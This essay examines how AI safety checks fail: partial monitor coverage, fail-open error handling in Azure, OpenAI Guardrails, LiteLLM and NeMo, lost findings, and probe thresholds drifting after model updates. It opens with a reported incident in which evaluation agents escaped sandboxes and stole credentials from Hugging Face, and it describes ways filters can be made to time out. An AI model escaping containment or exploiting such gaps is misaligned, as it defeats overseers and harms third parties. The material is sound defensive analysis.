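AI companies have to connect monitors to their own research as well. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Agents in those tests escaped their sandboxes (isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet) and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to the models' behaviour and partly to gaps in what the company's safeguards covered.

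OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes as it works. They covered "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use and many, but not all, of the reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models. In these runs, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

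OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents began extracting credentials from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, so monitoring might have alerted OpenAI about nine days earlier. The estimate is probably optimistic because it is for the monitoring system OpenAI had in late August. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's detection of these kinds of behaviour, so the July version might have missed more.

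OpenAI ran these evaluations with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to find out what the models could do. Some of those safeguards would have affected the result. In a later test, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI used ChatGPT's system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model. A filter that blocked attempted attacks would also interfere with a test of the model's ability to attack. But this reason does not apply to a monitor, which can record what an agent does without changing the test.

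The incident also shows why the share of traffic a monitor covers can be misleading. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agent sessions a week, 9,500 for routine coding and 500 for security tests. If a serious incident occurs in one of every 100,000 coding sessions and one of every 1,000 security tests, the laboratory should expect 0.095 incidents a week from coding and 0.5 from the tests. A monitor on every coding session and none of the tests would cover 95% of the sessions but only 16% of the expected incidents.

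OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, during a pause in training that The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reported in August. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, the requirement also covers all other internal tool use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company monitors all tool use in Astra's public deployment, at a "significant compute cost".

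eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) puts the cost of the new continuous monitoring at roughly 20% extra computation relative to the work that OpenAI monitors. That is far more than the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimates for its newest classifiers, but OpenAI's system has a broader task. It follows an agent's reasoning and actions and includes automated investigators that examine suspicious cases.

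eWeek describes this as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring, which slightly overstates it. If a cluster ran 100 units of work and monitored all of it, monitoring would add 20 units and take up one sixth of the total. The cost of covering one more type of work can be much smaller. If security tests used 5% of a laboratory's computing, monitoring them would add about 1% to its total. Cost is therefore a reason to think carefully about monitoring the largest workloads, but a poor reason to leave out a small and dangerous one.

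### Listing the exceptions instead

A team can define a safety check's coverage by listing what to check or by listing what to exempt. Both lists can give the same coverage when they are first written, but a new feature goes unchecked under the first approach until someone adds it to the list. Under the second, the check applies to the new feature until someone exempts it, which extends Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to coverage.

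Suppose the homework service adds voice messages. If its rule is to check typed questions and uploaded essays, the voice feature can launch without anyone thinking about the filter. If its rule is to check everything pupils send, the developers will find that the text filter can't process recordings. They then have to decide whether to transcribe the recordings first or ask someone to approve an exception, and either choice may delay the launch.

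In Amazon Bedrock, the effect of omitting a setting depends on which setting it is. An ordinary request that leaves out the guardrail goes unchecked unless something else enforces one. An administrator can also enforce a guardrail across an account, and AWS's *AccountEnforcedGuardrailInferenceInputConfiguration* specifies that it applies to all models if the administrator gives no details about particular ones. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, describes a permission rule that allows calls to a model only if they include a specified guardrail, so developers who forget it should get an error immediately.

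Similarly, if an administrator mistypes the LiteLLM setting that limits a guardrail to streamed or non-streamed requests, and LiteLLM finds the error at startup, it logs a warning and runs the guardrail on both kinds of request.

Rules like these cover only the requests that pass through the point where the team enforces them, so the team has to know which requests don't. LiteLLM's default_on covers every request that passes through the gateway, but an application with its own credentials for the model provider can bypass the gateway. The permission rule that Classmethod describes supports four Bedrock operations, so an administrator would need to check whether any others can reach a model.

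OpenAI does not explain how it chose which work to monitor before July, but the result resembles a list of what to include. Its new requirement is based on the model's capability and tool use, so it automatically covers any new evaluation that meets both conditions. However, a laboratory may not know how capable a new model is until it has run the evaluations, so it is safer to treat an untested model as above the threshold.

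In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some workloads had run with monitoring off. Help Net Security reported that the company plans to require a monitoring safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of workload and to automatically terminate any workloads that fall short. A new kind of experiment would have to stop until someone had considered how to monitor it. This will sometimes delay harmless work, and researchers may press for quick approvals if reviews are slow.

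An exception list might not have prevented the July incident. OpenAI deliberately reduced the safeguards on those evaluations, and someone might have listed the evaluations as exceptions for the same reason. But that person would have had to write down that agents attempting to exploit software would run without a monitor, and a colleague could have asked why. Exceptions tend to outlast their reasons, so each one should have a named owner and an expiry date, after which the check applies again unless someone renews the exception.

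## What happens when a safety check errors or times out

Even a filter that receives every request will sometimes fail to return a result. Its server may be down or overloaded. The application then has to either continue without the check or refuse the request. Developers can make this choice without realising it, in the few lines of code that handle errors.

### How an error becomes "allow"

When a pupil asks the homework service a question, the application sends the text to the filter and waits for a verdict. The filter normally returns one, but sometimes it returns an error, a reply the application can't read, or nothing at all. The developer sets a timeout so that the application doesn't wait forever. If no reply arrives in that time, the application treats this as an error.

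An error usually stops a program unless the developer has written code to catch it. A developer who doesn't want a filter outage to crash the whole service might write something like this:

```
function flags_for(question):
    try:
        reply = ask_filter(question, timeout = 2 seconds)
        return reply.flags
    on any error:
        return []

if flags_for(question) is empty:
    send question to the model
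else:
    refuse
```

The result is an empty list whether the safety check crashes or finds nothing wrong, as in the earlier table of stored results, so the code sends the question to the model in both cases. The program therefore lets every question through during an outage, although the developer never decided that it should.

The line "on any error" also covers mistakes that won't go away by themselves. If someone mistypes the filter's address or lets its password expire, every call to the filter fails, and the service runs without a filter until somebody notices.

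Some vendors offer this behaviour as an explicit option. NeuralTrust, a security company, publishes sample code for its TrustGuard service that lets the developer choose what happens when the service is unreachable. If the developer has chosen to fail open, the code returns the status "allow" with an empty list of findings and logs a warning that the traffic was "NOT inspected". If the developer has chosen to fail closed, the code returns a 503 error, the standard web code for an unavailable service.

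A shorter timeout leaves more slow checks without a verdict, while a longer one keeps users waiting. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* lists a default timeout of ten seconds and a recommended range of one to 60 seconds for Prisma AIRS, a filter from the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### Text that gets out before the verdict

An application can fail closed only if it still has something to withhold, which depends on when the check runs. Running the check before the model starts is simplest, but the user has to wait for both. If the check takes half a second and the model takes three seconds, the user waits 3.5 seconds. Running them in parallel cuts the wait to three seconds.

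A system can check a question while the model is answering without releasing anything early. LiteLLM has a mode that does this by holding the answer until the check finishes. If the check fails, the operator has wasted some computation but can still refuse.

Agents are harder to check in parallel because they can act before they finish answering. According to Arcjet, a security vendor, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs checks on the user's input in parallel with the agent by default. If the agent sends an email before the check finishes, stopping the agent won't unsend it.

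Streaming causes a similar problem with text. OpenAI labels two of its example programs "Streaming (fast)", which displays the answer while the checks run, and "Blocking (slow)", which completes the checks first. Suppose the model writes 50 words a second and the filter takes two seconds to check them. A reader will have about 100 words of a harmful answer before the application can cut it off. If the filter never responds and the timeout is ten seconds, a 500-word answer will be on the screen before the check times out. Even if the developer chose to fail closed, the reader may already have read or copied all of it. To avoid this, the application has to hold back each piece of text until the filter has cleared it, which loses some of the speed of streaming.

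An error in one check can cause a monitor to skip another. LiteLLM's logging-only mode checks the question and the answer after the answer has been sent. By default, the gateway skips the check on the answer if the check on the question fails with an error or returns a verdict that would have blocked the question. Flagged questions still reach the model in this mode, so the operator gets no verdict on the answers most worth examining. The setting logging_only_continue_on_input_failure makes the gateway check the answer anyway.

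### Azure's missing verdicts

Microsoft tells developers that if Azure's content filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering." The application receives the answer with status 200, the usual code for success. An error object in the content_filter_results field indicates the failure, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object, but an application that doesn't will display the unfiltered answer.

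The message is easy to misread, because "not filtered" could also mean that the filter checked the text and removed nothing. The behaviour also seems inconsistent with Microsoft's rule that customers need approval to turn the filter off, since an outage leaves any customer's requests unfiltered without that approval.

Checking for the error may be harder than the documentation suggests. In January 2025, a developer reported on Microsoft's community forum that Azure's standard filter had missed a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting, so they had added it to a custom blocklist. The blocklist worked on prompts, but every check on an answer returned the error.

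In the response the developer posted, the documented field, content_filter_results, was empty. The error was in a field called content_filter_result, without the final "s". A developer who followed Microsoft's advice would have checked the empty field and found no error. The response also listed "stop" as the reason for finishing, as a normal answer would. The answer happened to be harmless because the model interpreted the word as clapping.

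A response from January 2024 in *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, has the same mismatch. The answer was empty, although the response listed 1,192 tokens (pieces of words) of output, so the developer could at least see that something was wrong. Microsoft may have fixed the mismatch since, but an application that checks both fields for the error would be safe either way.

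### Defaults in safety libraries

OpenAI's Guardrails library, which adds checks to applications that call a language model, also fails open by default. If a check finds a violation, the library raises an exception, which stops the request unless the developer handles it, as OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains. If a check can't run, the library continues and reports `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value it reports for a harmless request. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure, so a typo in the settings could disable a check on every request.

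OpenAI's *Types* lists two further fields in each result, execution_failed and original_exception, which record the failure and let a developer who knows about them tell a crash from a clean verdict. OpenAI calls the default mode "Fail-Safe" and the stricter one "Fail-Secure". These names follow the lock trade's usage and could mislead a developer who knows "fail safe" from computer security.

Mend, another security company, has a library with the same default, which it explains by saying that an execution error "is not treated as a safety violation". This doesn't settle whether the request should go ahead, because an application can refuse a request without recording a violation. Separating errors from violations is sensible for record-keeping, since a crash is no evidence that the user did anything wrong, and counting crashes as violations would distort the statistics.

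LiteLLM's general connector for outside guardrails, by contrast, blocks the request on any error by default. According to LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, a developer can choose to let requests through either only when the guardrail is unreachable or after any error. In the second case, the request proceeds "as if the guardrail were not configured", and LiteLLM logs a critical-level entry each time. If the guardrail returns a valid decision to block, LiteLLM still blocks the request.

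An application can have several layers of error handling with different defaults. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, provides a guardrail that runs through LiteLLM's connector. If LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler, the default is to block the request. If LiteLLM reaches Fiddler but one of Fiddler's own detectors times out, the default is to let the request through. A team that read only about LiteLLM's default could wrongly conclude that the whole system fails closed.

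| Product | Default when the check fails | How to get the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's content filter | Completes the request unfiltered | Have the application look for the error and refuse |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Continues and reports no violation | Set raise_guardrail_errors to true |
| Mend's library | Continues and reports no violation | Set raise_guardrail_errors to true |
| LiteLLM's general connector | Blocks the request | Set fail_on_error to false |
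| Prisma AIRS through LiteLLM | Blocks the request | Set fallback_on_error to "allow" |
| Fiddler's internal detectors | Let the request through | Set failure_mode to closed |

Changing one of these settings doesn't always change the behaviour. Fiddler warns that versions of LiteLLM before 1.91.0 accept fail_on_error but silently ignore it.

With Prisma AIRS, a developer can choose to let requests through while the service is unavailable, but configuration errors always block them. This distinction is sensible because an outage usually ends without the developer doing anything, while a wrong setting stays wrong until someone corrects it. If that setting blocks every request, the team will probably correct it the same day.

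### The case in security guidance for failing closed

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks in web applications. The 2025 edition adds a category in tenth place, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which SecurityWeek reports includes failing open. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* advises developers to design systems that fail closed, so that security controls still apply under abnormal conditions.

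MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses under the new category. They include CWE-636 (failing open) and two that closely match the pseudocode above, CWE-390 (detecting an error without acting on it) and CWE-396 (catching every kind of error with the same code). Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) summarizes OWASP's position that an application can go wrong by not preventing an unusual event, not noticing it, or responding badly to it. The homework service's code notices the failure but responds badly.

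Security databases have begun to apply this standard to AI products. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent program, that let users install a new plugin even when its security scan failed. Cybersecurity Help classifies the flaw under CWE-636 and rates the risk as low.

Azure's outage behaviour also seems to fit MITRE's definition of CWE-636, since Microsoft could have refused the request instead. However, much of the reasoning behind that definition comes from access control, where wrongly approving a request may give an intruder full access. A text filter that fails open may do much less damage than a login page that does, because the model can still refuse harmful requests. The operator has to weigh that damage against the disruption from an outage.

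### Weighing outages against unchecked requests

Suppose the model behind the homework service is available 99.9% of the time and the filter 99.5%, and they fail independently. If the service fails closed, it works only when both are available, which is 0.999 × 0.995, or about 99.4% of the time. It is then down for about 4.3 hours in a 30-day month. If it fails open, it is down only when the model is, for about 0.7 hours.

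At ten million requests a month, failing open lets about 50,000 through unchecked. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier examples, that includes about 50 harmful ones. If the model itself refuses 95% of those, two or three get a harmful answer. Failing closed would prevent those two or three answers but would also turn away almost 50,000 harmless requests, so failing open looks reasonable for a homework service.

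The comparison changes when the harm is more serious or more likely. An operator should fail closed when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *V*

where *p* is the chance that serving a request causes harm, *c* is the share of that harm the filter would have caught, *H* is the cost of the harm when it happens, and *V* is the value of serving the request. The catch rate belongs in the formula because the operator already accepts the harm that gets past a working filter. To make the comparison exact, *V* should be the value of a request after subtracting that accepted harm.

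In the homework service, *p* is one in 20,000, because one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model answers one in 20 of those. Suppose the filter catches 95% and a served question is worth one cent. Failing closed is then better if the average harmful answer costs more than about $210.

An operator who wants to fail open for insults and closed for self-harm can't do so when the filter is down, because the filter is what distinguishes the two. The operator has to use the average cost of a harmful answer instead, and a few severe cases can dominate that average. If 99 out of 100 harmful answers cost $10 each and the other costs $100,000, the average is about $1,010, and the service should fail closed.

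These dollar figures are guesses, and real ones would be hard to defend, but the formula is still useful for comparing parts of a product. An agent that pays invoices may do $1 of work per action and risk losing $50,000. At the same *p* and *c*, the expected loss is about $2.40 per unchecked action, which is more than the work is worth, so the agent should stop even if the homework chat continues.

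### Failures that depend on the request

Some requests are more likely than others to make the filter fail, so the calculation's assumption that unchecked requests are as harmful as any others may not hold. A very long conversation takes longer to check and is more likely to hit the timeout. An unusual format may crash the filter. In the thread *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, one user reported that the error went away after removing a tool call from the request.

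An attacker can deliberately look for requests that make a safety check error or time out. MITRE illustrates CWE-636 with a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. The switch keeps a table of where each machine is connected. An attacker can force a failure by sending false addresses until the table overflows, and some switches then broadcast every message to every machine, including the attacker's.

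The effect on the homework service could be large even if the filter rarely fails. Suppose the filter fails on 0.5% of harmless requests but on 10% of harmful ones, because some users have learned to bury a harmful request in a very long message. Out of ten million requests, about 50,950 now go unchecked, and an operator who watched only the filter's failure rate would see it rise from 0.50% to 0.51%. But 1,000 of those unchecked requests are harmful instead of 50, which is about one in 51. Because *p* is about 20 times higher, failing closed is now justified if a harmful answer costs at least about $11, down from $210.

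Outages also come in blocks. The filter's 0.5% downtime is 3.6 hours a month, which could all fall in a single evening. If users notice that the service is answering questions it normally refuses, they may tell others while the filter is still down.

If the filter fails closed, someone who finds a message that crashes it can no longer get a harmful answer that way, but might be able to take the service offline for everyone by sending the message repeatedly. MITRE's remedy for the switch is to limit how many table entries each connection can use, so that flooding one connection doesn't affect the rest. The homework service could similarly limit the length of messages and the number each pupil can send. It could also run separate copies of the filter for chat and for uploaded essays, so that a very long essay can't leave the chat without a filter.

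### Options between refusing and allowing

The simplest alternative is to retry the check. LiteLLM's connector doesn't retry by default, but a developer can allow up to five retries. Each attempt gets the full timeout, so with a five-second timeout, one retry raises the longest wait to ten seconds and five retries raise it to 30. LiteLLM retries only if it reached the guardrail and then lost the connection or timed out. It doesn't retry a refused connection, because a server that refuses connections rarely recovers within the same request.

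Retrying works well when the cause was temporary, such as a dropped connection. If the request itself caused the failure, the second attempt will probably fail too, and the user will have waited twice as long.

A backup check can help more. Suppose the homework service has a simpler filter, perhaps a list of banned phrases, that is available 99% of the time and fails independently of the main one. Both filters are then down together only 0.005% of the time. If the service fails closed when both are down, it is unavailable for about 0.76 hours a month, compared with 0.72 hours from the model's own outages alone. If it fails open, about 500 requests a month go through unchecked, down from 50,000 without the backup.

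The backup will miss things that the main filter would catch, so a pass from it is weaker evidence that a message is safe. The two are also more likely to fail together if they run on the same servers or have trouble with the same long messages. Checking messages against a list of phrases inside the application avoids at least the reliance on shared servers.

LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes how to chain guardrails. When one fails, the administrator can set the gateway to try the next one, allow the request, block it or return a custom message. "Fails" could mean that the guardrail crashed or that the content did not pass, so a team that wants to use the chain as a backup should test it with the main guardrail switched off.

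The application can hold work that isn't urgent until the filter recovers. The homework service's nightly reports for teachers lose little value if they arrive two hours late, but holding a chat answer that long is hardly better than refusing it.

If an agent's safety filter fails, the operator can disable only the risky tools. A scheduling assistant without a working filter could still read the calendar and suggest times, but not send invitations. OpenAI's Guardrails library handles violations similarly. By default, when a check flags a tool call, the library blocks that call but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A developer could do the same when a check errors or times out, which would keep the assistant mostly useful during an outage.

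### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing every action is a poor response for a machine that is already moving. A robot arm that freezes while pressing on someone's hand keeps pressing. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which actions a robot may still take when its safety check is unavailable.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a policy of this kind for robots controlled by a language model. Before a task starts, a human operator signs a description of it that lists, for example, which objects the robot may handle and which rooms it may enter. A separate program then checks every action the model proposes against the signed description. The robot rejects the action if the description has expired, a field is missing, or the checking program hits an error.

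The exception is a small set of emergency actions. The robot may stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask for human help. A separate policy with narrow conditions governs these actions, so they remain available when the main check fails. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn against letting the robot's controller carry out the model's raw instructions just because the checking program has crashed. This failure policy is part of their design, but their experiments test whether the program rejects unauthorised actions, not how a robot behaves during an outage.

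The operator of a chat service can also prepare emergency responses. If the homework service's filter is down and a pupil writes about wanting to hurt herself, an unchecked answer could be harmful, but so could a bare error message. The operator can write a short reply in advance that says the service is unavailable and gives a helpline number. During an outage, the application can show this reply to every pupil without checking their messages.

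## When the check runs but its finding is lost

A filter can examine a request, detect the harm and still change nothing. No error appears, because each component has worked correctly. The fault is in a connection, either between the content and the field the filter reads or between the filter's result and the code that should act on it.

### How NeMo Guardrails lost a match

In the NeMo Guardrails case that Liao reproduced, the detector compares text with a list of forbidden patterns. NVIDIA, which develops the toolkit, presents this check as a way to detect and block material such as credit card numbers. In the faulty version, the detector found a match in the model's output, but the output passed anyway.

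The toolkit kept detecting and blocking in separate pieces of code. A detector could return its result in any form, so its developer could attach an output mapping, a short function that turned the result into "block" or "don't block". If there was no mapping, the toolkit used a fallback. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* gives the rules:

- If the result is true or false, true means allowed and false means blocked.
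- If the result is a number, anything below 0.5 means blocked.
- Any other result means allowed.

The pattern detector returns a record containing an is_match field, the text, and a list of the patterns that matched. A record is neither a number nor a true-or-false value, so the fallback would allow it regardless of the value of is_match, which probably explains why the output passed. The fix was a single mapping that, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*, returns "blocked" when there is a match.

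The fault would have been easier to notice if the detector had simply returned true for "match found" and false otherwise. The fallback would then have allowed every match and blocked all the clean text, and users would have complained immediately. Because the detector returned a record instead, the toolkit allowed everything, as it would have if all the text had been clean.

The fallback gave permission when it couldn't interpret a result, which broke the principle of fail-safe defaults. NVIDIA has since removed it. Under NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, the toolkit no longer infers a decision from a number or a record, and its built-in checks must return an explicit "allow", "block" or "transform" (rewrite). Code that still supplies an output mapping now causes an error, which alerts its developer.

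NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list two similar corrections in the same version, 0.24.0. The toolkit used to count a content-safety check as successful when it couldn't parse the reply, and it now reports the error. It also used to return a pass when an application requested particular checks on a message through an endpoint and those checks couldn't run. It now returns an error in that case too.

Even an explicit decision can get lost. If a developer writes a custom sequence of steps without an instruction to refuse and stop when the check returns "block", the sequence carries on. The toolkit also doesn't apply a check's rewrites to streamed answers, so a check that replaces card numbers with asterisks could work in a test without streaming and do nothing in a product that streams.

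### Eighteen confirmed cases

The NeMo case was one of 18 that Liao confirmed in 11 groups of projects. All came from fixes developers had already made to public software for building or testing AI applications. LiteLLM, the gateway discussed earlier, accounts for four, and Promptfoo, a testing tool, for three. NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel have two each, and seven other projects have one each. Twelve are in Python, which most of these projects use, but the other six are in TypeScript, Java and C#, so the problem isn't limited to one language.

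In fourteen cases, the software did not stop, change or limit something when it should have. In five, it let through content that the repaired version blocks or rewrites. In three, an agent's tool ran, or the software chose its next step, without the intended stop, which may be there so that a person can approve the action. In the other six, an existing control, such as a limit on tool use or an updated rule, did not take effect.

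The remaining four cases are less direct. In three, evidence was left out of the material given to a verifier or a safety prompt. In the fourth, evidence was hidden from a component that observes the system.

Liao sorts the 18 cases into four families, according to where the connection broke.

Five are "carrier" failures, in which the content moves to a field that the check doesn't read. In Promptfoo, for instance, evidence was missing from an evaluator's input, so the evaluator could judge only what remained. Suppose the homework service starts storing uploaded essays in a field called "attachments", while its filter still reads only "message". The filter will still run on every upload, but it will check only the accompanying message, such as "please mark this", and not the essay.

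Another five are "adapter" failures, in which the check produces the right result but nothing connects that result to the action. One is the NeMo pattern detector. The others occurred in LiteLLM's guardrails and Semantic Kernel's filters.

Four are "authority" failures, in which two sources disagree and the software relies on the wrong one, often because that source is out of date. For example, an agent's request to delete a file might exist both as a summary for display and as the command the tool will execute. If the two differ and the check reads the summary, it can approve an action that nobody intended. In one of LiteLLM's cases, the gateway held policies in memory, where an old rule can stay in force after an administrator has changed it.

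The last four are "surface" failures, in which the application handles a new kind of input or output that the check doesn't examine. NeMo's second case involved messages that combine text with other media.

A fault in the AI module for Drupal, a system for building websites, resembles the surface failures, although it is not one of Liao's cases. In March 2026, ajv009 reported in *RegexpGuardrail::processOutput() unconditionally returns a PassResult* that a pattern check worked on users' messages but never examined the model's answers. When an administrator assigned the check to answers, it returned a pass with the explanation that output processing was "not applicable".

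A ready-made configuration for Drupal used this check to look for email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and bank account numbers, and was described as protecting both user input and model output. An administrator who tested it by typing in an email address would have seen it work. ajv009 suggests reproducing the fault by asking the model a question whose answer contains an email address, which then comes back unfiltered. The explanation attached to the pass was accurate, but software that read only the result would have treated "not applicable" as "nothing found".

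### Testing with a marker

Liao confirmed each case by running the software as it was just before the repair and just after it. The test puts a known piece of text, the marker, only in the part of the data that the repair affected. It then asks whether the check received the marker and, if the case involves a decision, whether the right action followed. A case counts as confirmed if the old version fails and the repaired one succeeds. The failures followed four patterns:

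| What the check had to work with | What the old version did | What the repair did |
|---|---|---|
| The marker never arrived | Took no action | Restored the marker's route to the check |
| The check received the marker | Took no action | Connected the result to the action |
| Information from an outdated source | Made the wrong decision | Selected the right source |
| An outdated rule | Applied the outdated rule | Loaded the current rule |

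Where the marker appears matters more than how harmful it looks. If a tester sends a well-known jailbreak prompt and the application copies it into every field, a check that reads the old field will find the prompt and block the request, so both the faulty and the repaired version pass the test. If the marker appears only in the new field, the faulty version misses it and fails the test.

Asking both questions is also necessary. In the NeMo case, the detector received the marker and recognised it, so a test of the detector alone would have passed. A test of the action alone would have revealed a fault, but not whether to repair the route to the check or the link from its result to the action.

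An ordinary functional test checks whether the application still returns a sensible answer in the right format. It can still pass when a finding is lost, because the only effect of the loss is to let an answer through. Liao compared the methods on five cases, including NeMo and Haystack, a framework for building AI applications, and the ordinary tests passed in all five.

Testing each component separately doesn't help much either. NeMo's pattern detector would pass its test by matching a forbidden pattern, and the blocking code would pass its test by stopping the output when given a decision to block. Neither test would run the step between them, where the fault lay. Different people may also maintain the two components, and each could reasonably believe that theirs works.

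### How common these failures are

Liao's cases show that findings can get lost in several ways, but not how often this happens. The study selected cases that could be reproduced, and it could include only faults that somebody had already noticed and repaired, because the test needs a repaired version for comparison.

Liao confirmed no cases in a random sample of 55 merged changes (edits accepted into a project's code), but with a sample that small, the true share could still be as high as about 5%. A later audit used rules fixed in advance and covered 300 recently closed proposals for changes, 186 of which had been merged. A search for relevant terms found 27 candidates. One was confirmed as a new case beyond the original 18, three were still awaiting reproduction, and the other 23 were excluded.

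Repairs of this kind therefore seem to be a small share of all code changes. That share is a poor guide to how many products are losing findings now, because thousands of applications may use the affected feature of a single faulty library, or none may.

The study also doesn't show that any of the 18 connections once worked and then broke. It classes eight as gaps in coverage of something new, where the protection may never have existed. Rerunning old tests after every update can catch a connection that breaks, but a feature that never had a working check needs a new test when it launches.

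### Libraries that do nothing by default

Sometimes a finding has no effect because a library's designers chose that as the default. Guardrails AI's library supplies checks called validators, each with a setting, on_fail, for what to do when content doesn't pass. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* lists options that include asking the model to try again, removing the offending part, withholding the answer and raising an exception. The default, "noop" (short for "no operation"), records the failure and returns the text unchanged.

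Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail Actions* gives noop as the default action when validation fails. Its example checks the sentence "Hello, my name is John Doe and my email is john.doe@example.com" for personal information. The validator finds some and sets validation_passed to false, but the library still returns the whole sentence in a field called validated_output. A developer who displayed that field without first checking validation_passed would publish the personal information, and could not tell from the field's name that validation had failed.

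With this setting, the validator is a monitor rather than a filter. This can be useful to a team that wants to count a new rule's false positives before letting it block anything, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment. But a developer who never set on_fail, unlike a team running a deliberate trial, may believe that the validator is blocking.

Unlike the earlier failures, this one leaves entries in the log. If the homework service's filter used noop, it would still record 10,940 flags a day, but every flagged question would go on to the model. An operator who assumed each flag meant a block would think the filter was working well.

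Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends switching to exceptions as an application grows more complex. A developer who forgets to handle an exception will usually notice, because the request stops. Noop and exceptions are the only built-in actions that support streaming, so a team that relies on removing the offending part will have to switch to one of them if it wants to stream.

Amazon Bedrock reports a finding separately from the response to it. For a pattern filter, AWS's *GuardrailRegexFilter* lists one field for whether the filter detected a match and another for the action, which can be "BLOCKED", "ANONYMIZED" or "NONE". An operator can search for matches where the action was "NONE" and check whether the lack of action was intentional in each case.

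A monitor's finding can also get lost on its way to a person. If the alert travels through a gateway that has gone down, nobody receives it. The system in *When Errors Become Narratives* avoids this by sending notice of a gateway failure through a channel that doesn't depend on the gateway.

### A fixed threshold on a changed model

A finding can be lost even when every connection works, if the model changes and the filter's threshold doesn't. Linear probes, the low-compute classifiers that Anthropic uses as a first screen, are vulnerable to this because their input is the model's own intermediate numbers. Updating the model changes those numbers, so a probe built for the old version may score the same request differently.

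Suppose a probe flags any request that scores 5 or more. Three harmless requests score 1, 2 and 3, and two harmful ones score 6 and 7. After an update, every score is three points lower. The harmful requests now score 3 and 4, still higher than the harmless ones but below 5. The probe runs normally and returns "nothing found" for all five requests.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how much this happens with real updates. They trained each probe on harmful and harmless prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with its updated version, kept the probe and threshold unchanged, and measured again. The main results cover 18 comparisons on 16 updates of public models with up to nine billion parameters.

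Nine of the comparisons were mostly between a base model, which only continues text, and the version of it trained to follow instructions. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of them. The largest rise was on Mistral-7B, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The other nine comparisons mostly involved later updates to models that already followed instructions. The share at least doubled in two of these, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other six. The researchers also fed prompts to the models differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

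In all ten comparisons where false positives at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The extra false positives are easy to notice because users run into the refusals. The dangerous failure was the one large fall in detection, when Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2 and the probe went from catching 73.8% of harmful prompts to 36.5%. Shire and Kim call this failing open, although the probe still returned a verdict on every prompt, unlike a crashed filter.

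AUROC, a common measure of classifier quality, fell only from 0.978 to 0.973 after the change. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and the harmful prompts still ranked above the harmless ones almost as reliably as before. AUROC is calculated without a threshold, so it doesn't show that most of the scores are now below the threshold.

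A simple model comes close to these figures. In it, the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves of the same width, and the threshold initially flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 73.8% of the harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by one standard deviation, AUROC stays the same, but the probe now flags about 0.04% of the harmless prompts and 36% of the harmful ones.

If the homework service used this probe, its daily figures would change roughly as follows.

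| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged, out of 1,000 | 738 | 365 |
| Harmless requests flagged, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 550 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7% | 40% |
| Harmful requests with a verdict of "nothing found" | 262 | 635 |

Most of what the operator could see would look like an improvement. The system would wrongly refuse far fewer pupils, and anyone reviewing a sample of flags would find a larger share of them correct. The number of flags would fall by more than 90%, which should prompt an investigation, but a team that had just updated the model might credit the update.

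### Measuring again after an update

A team can detect the shift without labelling new examples. It runs the harmless prompts that it used to set the threshold through the updated model and measures the share that the probe flags. If the threshold was set to flag 1% of them and the probe now flags 0.05% or 15%, the threshold is out of date.

Shire and Kim also tested an estimate based on the mean and standard deviation of the scores on those prompts. If *T* is the threshold, *m*₀ and *s*₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the same figures afterwards, then

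estimated change = *P*(*Z* ≥ (*T* − *m*₁)/*s*₁) / *P*(*Z* ≥ (*T* − *m*₀)/*s*₀)

where *Z* follows the standard bell curve. The numerator estimates the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags now, and the denominator the share that it flagged before. The check raises a warning if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the simple model above, where every score falls by one standard deviation, it is about 0.04.

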